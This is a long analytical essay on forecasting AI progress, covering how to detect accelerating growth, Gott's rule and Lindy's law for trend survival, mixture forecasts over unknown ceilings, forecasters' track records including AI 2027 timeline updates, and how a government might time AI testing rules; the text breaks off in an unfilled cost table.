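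Li and colleagues ask the easier question of how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies ability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant if growth is steadily exponential and shrinks by a fixed percentage each time if growth is accelerating. The observer records the waits and then decides once which kind of growth produced them.

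Chance makes this hard at first, because one short wait could be luck. But the difference from a steady pace grows with every improvement, so the evidence builds up faster than the number of observations. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

$$n \approx 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where $\ell$ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. If acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer needs only about four times as many improvements.

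The time left at that point depends on the size of the improvements. The table applies the result to the loop with a ratio of 1.39 and a starting pace of roughly one doubling every 4.5 months. The last row uses the exact requirement of nine because the approximation is less accurate for large steps.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time to infinity, from the start | Expected time left at detection |
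|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 130 | 17 months | about 10 months |
| 10% | about 30 | 17 months | between 5 and 6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 19 months | less than 2 months |

An observer can recognise acceleration while most of the time is still left if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few big jumps, the evidence arrives almost too late to use. For AI, this is a reason to track small improvements inside companies rather than wait for new models to appear.

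Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. The calculation assumes that they know the original pace, know how strong the acceleration would be, and see every improvement when it happens. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the original pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Outsiders mostly see finished models and benchmark scores. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are much closer to the record the test requires, but Anthropic redacted them.

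Recognising an explosion would not reveal its date either. Even if an observer knew every parameter, their percentage uncertainty about the remaining time would stay the same as the end approached. Not knowing the ratio adds to the uncertainty, because an explosion is extremely slow when the ratio is barely above 1. Under the distribution that Li and colleagues fitted, an explosion that does happen typically takes 17 months, but has a 15% chance of taking more than five years.

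They also calculate how early a response must begin. If improvements double ability and preparations take twelve months, a government or company that wants a 95% chance of finishing in time must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example in the table begins at 4.5 months, which is already below that threshold.

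## Priors for how long a trend will last

Estimates based on chips, training data and feedback loops all depend on some understanding of what drives AI progress. A forecaster who trusts none of them still needs a prior for how long growth will last, which is the probability they assign before considering such details.

### An end without a date

People who doubt a steep AI forecast often answer that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

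1. Nothing in a finite world can grow exponentially forever.
2. AI ability is growing exponentially.
3. Therefore the growth of AI ability will end.

Hardly anyone disputes the conclusion, and Astral Codex Ten accepts it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. But the premises do not imply when growth will end, or that it will end in an S-curve, since it could also stop abruptly or drop to a slower exponential. To conclude that AI will never reach some worrying level, a sceptic needs a further premise, that growth will end before AI gets there. The first two premises do not support it. Both were just as true in 2019, and METR's time horizon has doubled about fifteen times since then.

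Defenders of the slogan argue more convincingly that a model with no slowdown is incomplete. Exponential growth is certain to end eventually, and leaving that out will hurt anyone who acts on the model, just as an investor who never considered a crash loses as much as one who predicted there wouldn't be one.

An exponential is usually treated as a local model, like the rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. Engineers can use that rule without knowing exactly where a spring will fail because they avoid large stretches. AI forecasters can't stay within a safe range so easily, because after a year at the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon would be ten times longer than any in the present data.

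A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can leave it out of the model and estimate the probability that the trend will still hold at each future date. Drawing an S-curve with a guessed ceiling would only make the model look complete.

### Gott's rule

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and estimated that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993), where he used it to estimate how long humanity will last.

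Suppose a trend lasts for a total time $T$ and we come across it at a random moment, when a fraction $u$ of that time has passed. Its age is $a = uT$, so the time left is

$$T - a = a\left(\frac{1}{u} - 1\right)$$

This is at least $x$ times the age whenever $u$ is no more than $1/(1+x)$. Because the moment is random, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and therefore

$$P(\text{time left} \ge xa) = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

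With $x = 1$ the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that a trend will last as long again as it already has. This is Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander also used to estimate the wait for the next major advance in AI. For the Berlin Wall, Gott assumed a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it did, the time left would be between one third and three times the Wall's age when he visited.

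Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI progress as a whole. If the trend is seven years old, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. The table shows the rule's estimates in early December 2026 for four possible starting dates.

| Trend | Began | Chance of another year | Chance of another five years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 94% | 77% | about 2043 |
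| Scaling of language models | early 2019 | 89% | 61% | late 2034 |
| Faster growth in measured ability | mid-2024 | 71% | 32% | spring 2029 |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | 54% | 19% | early 2028 |

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, and a forecaster can defend any of the four. But the dates mark the starts of different trends, and one trend can end while another continues. If the faster growth that began in 2024 ended, the time horizon might go back to doubling every seven months, which would still be rapid progress. Together, the two middle rows give a 71% chance that the faster pace lasts another year, an 18% chance that growth falls back to something like the older pace, and an 11% chance that even the older trend ends.

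Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the same reasoning can apply to other quantities that build up over time, so a trend's age doesn't have to be measured in years. If we count doublings of the time horizon instead, the trend since 2019 is about fifteen doublings old. Another year at the current pace would add 3.3 doublings, and the rule gives an 82% chance that the trend will last that long, compared with 89% when we count in years. The median headroom would be another fifteen doublings, which would take four and a half years at the current pace.

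### What the rule assumes about lifetimes

Under Gott's rule, something of age $a$ has a chance $a/t$ of surviving to age $t$. This distribution is heavy-tailed, so very long lifetimes are much more common than they would be if the risk of ending were known and constant, as it is for a radioactive atom of a known kind. An old atom is as likely to decay in the next minute as a new one, so its age doesn't help predict how long it will last.

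Ord shows that age becomes informative if the risk is constant but unknown. Suppose that a trend ends at a rate $k$ per year, and that $k$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to $K$. For a given $k$, the chance of surviving to age $t$ is $e^{-kt}$. The average over all the possible values is

$$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

once $Kt$ is large. The chance that a trend of age $a$ survives to age $t$ is then $S(t)/S(a) \approx a/t$, which is Gott's rule again. Nothing about the trend has become sturdier with age. We have only gained evidence that its risk was low all along.

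The risk of a trend ending can even rise with its age. If it rises in proportion to age and we don't know how steeply, Ord's calculation gives a chance of $1/(1+x)^2$ that the trend will last another $x$ times its current age. The chance of another year then falls from 89% to 79% for the trend that began in 2019, and from 71% to 50% for the one that began in mid-2024.

The squared formula also follows from a common version of Lindy's law in which the average time left, rather than the median, equals the age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law, stated it this way. Astral Codex Ten also says that a process lasts about as long again "on average", but its 22% figure comes from the median version. The average version gives a 40% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years.

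If the risk rises exponentially, the effect disappears. For example, the older adults get, the less time they can expect to have left. The risk to AI progress could also rise steeply, because several of its inputs will reach estimated limits before 2032 if they keep growing at recent rates.

### Objections to applying it

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Carlton Caves (2008) argues that Gott's reasoning doesn't support predictions about anything whose age we know. About half the crowd at a baseball game may be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give a 60-year-old spectator an even chance of reaching 120. Caves says we should instead start with our prior for the total lifetime $T$ and rule out lifetimes shorter than the known age. The result matches Gott's rule only if the prior was proportional to $1/T^2$, which favours no particular time scale.

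To make the point, in 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten that it would not live to twice its current age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By mid-2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

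Gott's own tests went much better. Of the 44 Broadway plays running when the *Nature* paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the rule's 95% range. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the 95% range for remaining lifetime is wide, running from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times that age. Ord also shows that guessing something will last as long again as it already has is too high as often as it is too low for any distribution of lifetimes, including human ones. A rule can be well calibrated over a whole population and still give terrible forecasts for the very young and the very old.

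Caves still considers the rule the best available guess when we can't identify any relevant time scale. For AI we can identify several. For example, a large data centre takes about two years to build, and spending on a training run can't keep growing indefinitely without straining a national economy. In an earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves suggested a compromise in which the risk of ending falls with age but still depends on a known time scale.

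A known minimum risk has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster is sure that war, financial crisis or regulation has at least a 5% chance of ending rapid AI progress each year. The chance that the trend lasts another 20 years is then at most 36%, however long it has already lasted. For a trend dated from 2010, Gott's rule alone gives a 45% chance.

The time at which we ask may not be random either. Few people asked about a ceiling on language models in 2019, and many more did once the models became useful or alarming. If people start asking only when half of a trend's life is over, the chance that it lasts another year falls from 89% to 78% for the trend that began in 2019, and from 71% to 41% for the one that began in 2024. Choosing the starting date after seeing the data also biases the forecast. A forecaster who dates the trend from its latest acceleration will always see a young trend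 and so expect it to end soon.

Astral Codex Ten agrees that the best way to forecast a process is to understand it, and offers Lindy's law only as a fallback. It argues that people who say AI will never reach some level must either produce a model of AI progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law. This reasonable demand applies equally to people who expect growth to continue for decades. Under Lindy's law, a trend that began in early 2019 has only a 28% chance of lasting another 20 years.

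### Bends that forecasters announced too early

The International Energy Agency's solar projections are the best-known series of forecasts that predicted too early that a trend would level off. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared 13 editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* with the solar capacity actually installed worldwide each year. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra said that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector would hardly grow or would shrink. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the same pattern, in which the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations but then projected that annual installations would stay nearly flat.

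In the main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook, annual solar additions fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By the agency's latest figures, the world added 634 gigawatts in 2025, about seven times as much.

In the IEA's defence, these long-range scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead, and governments kept adopting new ones. But its five-year market reports are forecasts, and they were wrong in a similar way. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that editions before 2016 consistently forecast that renewable growth would drop in the first year and then stay at the lower rate, but growth kept increasing.

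United Nations population projections contain a similar error for countries with falling birth rates, according to Astral Codex Ten. Birth rates kept falling at a steady pace, but each new projection showed the decline slowing. The decline may finally be leveling off in South Korea, where the fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and then rose slightly in 2024. The essay reports that rates in Chile and Colombia are still falling. The lower limit of zero was too far below actual rates to help forecasters predict when the decline would level off.

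Astral Codex Ten included these examples, along with the early-2026 logistic fit to METR's data, in what it calls a hall of fame of misidentified S-curves. They show that experts can predict a bend too early for many years in a row, but a list made up only of failures can't show how often such predictions fail.

### Bends that extrapolators missed

Forecasters can also expect a trend to last too long, as Intel did with processor speeds. Its first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3,800, just over twelve doublings later. Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10,000 megahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version because faster clocks had made chips run too hot and use too much power. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6,200 megahertz, less than one doubling above the 2004 speed.

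In 2004, Gott's rule would have given this 33-year-old trend in clock speed a 97% chance of lasting another year. Engineers had better information. Pat Gelsinger, then an Intel executive, had warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. Growth in total computing power slowed much less than growth in clock speed, because chipmakers began putting several processor cores on each chip.

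Nuclear power fell even further short of forecasts. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but only about a hundred were running that year.

Solar power may now belong on this list. The International Energy Agency expects the world to add 547 gigawatts in 2026, a drop of 14% and the first in over a decade, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, down from the 649 it was still forecasting in August. Both give China as the main cause. Since a reform there in 2025, solar and wind producers have had to sell their power on the open market, for much less than they used to get.

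It is unclear whether this bend will last. Annual additions also fell in 2018, according to figures from the consultancy GlobalData in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), but they then resumed a much longer rise. GlobalData expects a recovery from 2027. The International Energy Agency has again forecast nearly flat additions, with 3.6 terawatts from 2026 to 2031, as reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That is about 600 gigawatts a year, slightly below the 2025 level. The agency has predicted a plateau too early before, but it could be right this time, and its past errors are not evidence that the Chinese reform will have no lasting effect.

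### Choosing a fair reference class

A forecaster who wants to know how often trends bend early needs a reference class, a set of comparable trends whose outcomes are known. Famous forecasting errors make a poor reference class because people remember forecasts that fail badly. Gott's test on world leaders is a better model, since it included everyone in power on one date, whatever happened to them later. For technology, we could list every measure that had been growing exponentially for at least five years on January 1, 2000, and record how long each one kept growing that way. The list would include clock speed, which had been growing exponentially for 28 years by that date and continued for about five more.

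The 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied may be the closest thing in the forecasting literature to an unbiased sample, since nobody chose them because forecasts about them had failed. Exponential forecasts did worst on these technologies, which gives a very different impression from solar power. But the rare jumps in the sample make it a poor match for AI.

Even with a complete list, someone would have to decide what counts as one trend. Clock speed, transistor counts and total computing power could count as three trends or one, and that choice would change the share of trends that survived. The share also depends on how long a pause has to last before it counts as an end. If one bad year is enough, then by GlobalData's count solar growth ended in 2018.

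The choice of prior also depends on how broad the class of trends is. Ord notes that radioactive isotopes in general follow the Lindy effect, although no single isotope does. In a mixed sample, the less stable isotopes tend to decay first, so an atom that has already lasted a long time probably belongs to a more stable one. Similarly, Gott's rule could be roughly right for a broad mixture of technological trends but wrong for most of the narrower groups within it. It would then be a sensible prior for a forecaster who knows only a trend's age, but one who also knows what kind of trend it is should use the survival record of that kind, if there are enough past cases.

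## Building a forecast that carries the uncertainty

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling on AI progress can still estimate how likely AI is to reach a given level, and when. One way is to list the possible ceilings, give each a probability, and forecast whether and when AI would reach that level under each ceiling. Together, these forecasts form a mixture, with each weighted by the probability of its ceiling.

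### One threshold, many ceilings

Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the forecaster wants to know when it will reach 2,000 hours, a working year. The first two numbers roughly match METR's results from November 2026, but the priors below and the probabilities that follow from them are only illustrative. If growth stays exponential, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings, which takes about 20 months, until the summer of 2028.

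On a logistic curve with ceiling $K$, the horizon reaches a threshold $y^*$ later than the exponential does. The delay is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{K - y_0}{K - y^*}$$

where $d$ is the initial doubling time and $y_0$ is today's level. A ceiling of 4,000 hours, twice the threshold, adds only about 3.5 months, and a ceiling of 20,000 hours adds about two weeks. A ceiling of 2,200 hours, 10% above the threshold, adds about a year. With any ceiling below 2,000 hours, the horizon never gets there. Only a narrow band of ceilings just above the threshold causes a long delay, so uncertainty about a logistic ceiling splits the forecast into "about on trend" and "not with this technology".

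Someone who doesn't know even the ceiling's order of magnitude could spread the probability evenly in logarithms from 1 to 10,000 times today's level, so that each tenfold range gets a quarter. The threshold is 50 times today's level, and the chance that the ceiling lies below it is

$$\frac{\log 50}{\log 10{,}000} \approx 42\%$$

If the range extends to 100 million times today's level, the chance is about 21%.

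| Ceiling | Threshold reached after | Range up to 10,000 times | Range up to 100 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 hours | never | 42% | 21% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 hours | 24 months or more | 8% | 4% |
| Above 4,000 hours | 20 to 24 months | 50% | 75% |

A median date would summarize this forecast poorly. With the narrower range, the median is 24 months, but if the range stopped just below 2,500 times today's level, the median would be "never". It is better to report the chance of reaching the threshold with current methods and, separately, the likely date if it is reached.

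The result depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which no measurement fixes. The record is more informative about the lower end, because a logistic ceiling below about 240 hours would probably have slowed growth noticeably by now. Excluding those ceilings lowers the chance of "never" to 29% with the narrower range and 13% with the wider one. Uncertainty about the growth rate mainly affects the date. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would take about 40 months to reach the threshold, even with no ceiling.

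### Gradual slowdowns and successors

The split is this sharp because the example uses a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, which slows much sooner, a ceiling of 4,000 hours puts the threshold 45 months away, and even a ceiling of 400,000 hours puts it 26 months away. The chance of "never" is still 42%, but the other 58% spreads over several years. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape can weight each formula, as with the ceilings.

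A successor technology would shift some of the probability from "never" to "late". Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to estimate a median wait of nine years for an advance as important as the transformer. That gives a 36% chance of a successor within five years, which would move 15 of the 42 percentage points from "never" to "late". For an advance the size of reasoning models, the same rule gives a median wait of two years, which would move 30 points.

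### Error bars instead of a ceiling

Another approach is to fit no ceiling and let the error bars widen with time, as Farmer and Lafond did in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The forecast simply extends $\mu$. Each shock permanently moves the level from which later changes start, so the errors accumulate. If the forecaster estimates $\mu$ from $m$ yearly changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, relative to the estimated variance of one year's shock, is

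$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The second is larger whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only the preceding six years of data. Once they allowed for the tendency of fast years to follow fast years, the errors grew about as predicted the further ahead they forecast. Without that correction, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data there.

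The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

In their data, the typical yearly shock was about three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. If AI's time horizon behaved the same way, the typical yearly shock would be about 2.6 doublings. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, improved at less than half AI's rate. The central forecast after 20 months would again be 2,000 hours, but with a typical error of a factor of ten in either direction. After 40 months, the horizon would still have a 12% chance of being below 2,000 hours, even if the forecaster knew the average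 growth rate exactly.

That 12% shrinks as the years pass, but the 42% in the ceiling mixture does not. Farmer and Lafond's error bars allow for slowdowns like those in their sample, but their model doesn't allow growth to end permanently. Forecasters can combine the two methods, using the error bars to give the "about on trend" dates a more realistic spread and the prior over ceilings to set the probability that growth ends permanently.

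### How forecasts of AI have fared

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI changed little between two early surveys but moved 13 years closer between two later ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2058 in a 2016 survey and by 2060 in a 2019 survey. In a later series, the date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts notes that those two surveys were only fourteen months apart.

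The same experts expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey, the median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

Experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who relies on one expert's error bars therefore misses about half of the variation.

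In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Forecasts that AI would have small effects on economic output and employment held up well.

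Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd expected the top score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and that the forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Such a midpoint is likely to be wrong whichever trend continues. A mixture would have included both trends and given each a weight.

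Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. They did worse on revenue, expecting three leading companies to make a combined $16 billion a year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But these forecasters came mainly through an AI newsletter and its publisher's social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they don't represent forecasters in general.

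In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress on these benchmarks but were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power.

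### Judging forecasters during a boom

All these scores come from years in which AI improved quickly, which makes it hard to tell good judgment from optimism. Suppose one forecaster thinks growth cannot stop, and another gives it a 10% chance of stopping each year. Three years of growth are only about 1.4 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Still, the first forecaster will score better every year until growth stops.

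Many missed forecasts may also come from one mistake. The same acceleration raised test scores, time horizons and revenue, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have forecast all three too low.

The choice of questions also matters. In August 2026, Cotra scored ten forecasts made in January and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but no AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra did not automatically raise the odds of more extreme milestones, partly because the chosen tasks were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so it would be unwise to rely on recent scores alone when choosing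 who should forecast the ceiling.

### A model that gave 4% to what came next

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

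The group also used a quantitative model for much of 2026 to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one. With plain exponential growth, the second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

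*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the second assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the speed-up that would mark an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, ran the full model and adjusted the result.

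| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median was under four years away, but the 90% date was 44 years away. A tail this long leaves room for a lengthy plateau. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Lifland and Halstead had both moved the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered errors. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates.

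Agreement between extrapolations is weak evidence that they are accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group switched its focus to a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before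 2029. Now all the group's forecasters expect it in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a planner also has to account for the chance that somebody does.

Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also reran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, this discards more than 96% of the futures, and it relies on a little-tested part of the model. AI may be following one of the model's fastest futures, but the model could also be wrong, or the figure of 1.7 too high.

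How far to move the forecast depends on how easily the evidence could mislead. If we take the 4% at face value and assume a one-in-ten chance that METR's evidence would have looked like this without so large a speed-up, the probability of the speed-up rises from 4% to only 29%. If that chance was one in fifty, the probability rises to 68%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives reasons to doubt the figure. Anthropic may have greatly increased its computing power for experiments, and growth at twice the usual level could alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply that AI speeds up their work only about 1.3-fold, whereas Tadepalli's earlier explanation of Anthropic's acceleration assumed a sevenfold speedup. Even if AI soon automates AI research, Tadepalli argues, progress could still hit a ceiling in fields where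 useful data are harder to collect, and METR's findings are not evidence against that.

### Observations that should shift the weights

Tadepalli also calls reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster can guard against one-sided revisions by writing down in advance which observations would favour a plateau and which growth. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast but says it would have been better with intermediate predictions.

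Here "plateau" means a ceiling below 2,000 hours with current methods, and the starting probability is the 29% from the worked example. Each further doubling that arrives on schedule, with no visible slowdown, rules out more low ceilings.

| Horizon reached on trend | Time from now | Chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | now | 29% |
| 80 hours | 3.6 months | 21% |
| 160 hours | 7 months | 12% |
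| 320 hours | 11 months | 1% |

These figures assume a logistic slowdown. If growth could instead stop without warning, reaching 320 hours would rule out only the ceilings below 320 hours, and the chance of a plateau would fall from 42% to 26%. Most forecasters' estimates should fall between the two results.

For other observations, the forecaster has to judge how much more likely each one is with a plateau ahead than without one. Multiplying the odds of a plateau by that ratio gives the new odds. The ratios here are rough judgments:

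- **No new record on several broad measures for nine months.** At the current pace, the time horizon should double two and a half times in that period. If this is eight times as likely with a plateau ahead, 29% becomes 77%. One stalled measure would count for much less, since its hard tasks may have run out.
- **A doubling time of seven months, sustained for a year.** This could be the approach to a ceiling or a return to the older exponential. A ratio of two raises 29% to 45%, and the expected date moves much later in either case.
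- **Three generations of models with no gain on judgment tasks.** A ratio of 1.5 gives 38% for the overall horizon. For judgment tasks themselves, the evidence would be far stronger.
- **An outside assessment that finds Anthropic's acceleration at a second company.** A ratio of 0.7 lowers 29% to 22%.
- **A new method that raises the ceiling fourfold.** In the worked example, this lowers 29% to 10%. The forecaster would need evidence that the method adds headroom and doesn't just use up the existing headroom faster.
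- **Saturation of a single benchmark.** Models reach the top of a test whether or not a general plateau is near, so the odds should hardly change.

Lower spending on computing power would mainly affect the date. If growth in training compute halved and the doubling time rose to five months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 28 months instead of 20.

The forecaster should also keep separate forecasts for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, revising an earlier expectation of about four times. The forecaster also should not multiply the ratios for observations that share a cause. If one new model sets records on five similar tests, that is closer to one observation than to five.

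## Planning in government

A government can rarely wait until a forecast becomes certain, because laws take a long time to make. Suppose a ministry wants independent testers to examine any AI system with a time horizon of 2,000 hours before its developer releases it. Writing the rule, passing it and hiring the testers takes 24 months. On the trend that METR reported in November 2026, the best systems would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 months. The rule would take effect about four months late if the ministry started today, and about 16 months late if it first waited a year to see whether progress slows.

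With a lead time of $L$ and a doubling time of $d$, the ministry can work out how far below the level of concern $y^*$ it has to start:

$$y_{\text{start}} = y^* \cdot 2^{-L/d}$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have started when the horizon was about 20 hours, which the best models passed around the middle of 2026. At METR's original rate of seven months per doubling, it could wait until the horizon reaches 185 hours, which would be more than a year from now.

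Twenty-four months is quick for a major law. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, in a draft with no provisions for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added those provisions later, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could not fine the developers of such models until August 2026, 64 months after the proposal.

Acting early is also risky. If growth stops at 500 hours, the testers will have nothing to test, developers will have spent money preparing for the tests, and the ministry will have less credibility the next time it raises an alarm. Even if ability keeps rising, its effects may come slowly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use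 it widely. Rules written for rapid adoption could therefore be premature.

### One decision in four futures

When officials plan without a single forecast, they commonly test the same policy against a scenario set, a handful of contrasting futures. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the research organisation RAND, makes this test quantitative. Lempert and colleagues start with the candidate policies, run each through many futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Conventional analysis instead starts with the probability of each future and finds the best policy given those probabilities. Lempert and colleagues often compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's performance in some future and that of the best policy for that future.

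The ministry in the example has three options:

- **Full rule now.** The rule takes effect in month 24, whatever happens.
- **Wait a year.** The ministry starts work in month 12 if AI is still improving, and the rule takes effect in month 36.
- **Prepare, then trigger.** The ministry spends 18 months passing an enabling law and hiring a core of testers. It activates the rule, with six months' notice, only when the 2,000-hour level is six months away or less.

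Preparation costs 6 units, each month with the rule in force costs 1, and each month above 2,000 hours without the rule costs 5. These numbers are invented. The table adds up the costs over five years.

| Future | 2,000 hours reached | Full rule now | Wait a year | Prepare, then trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
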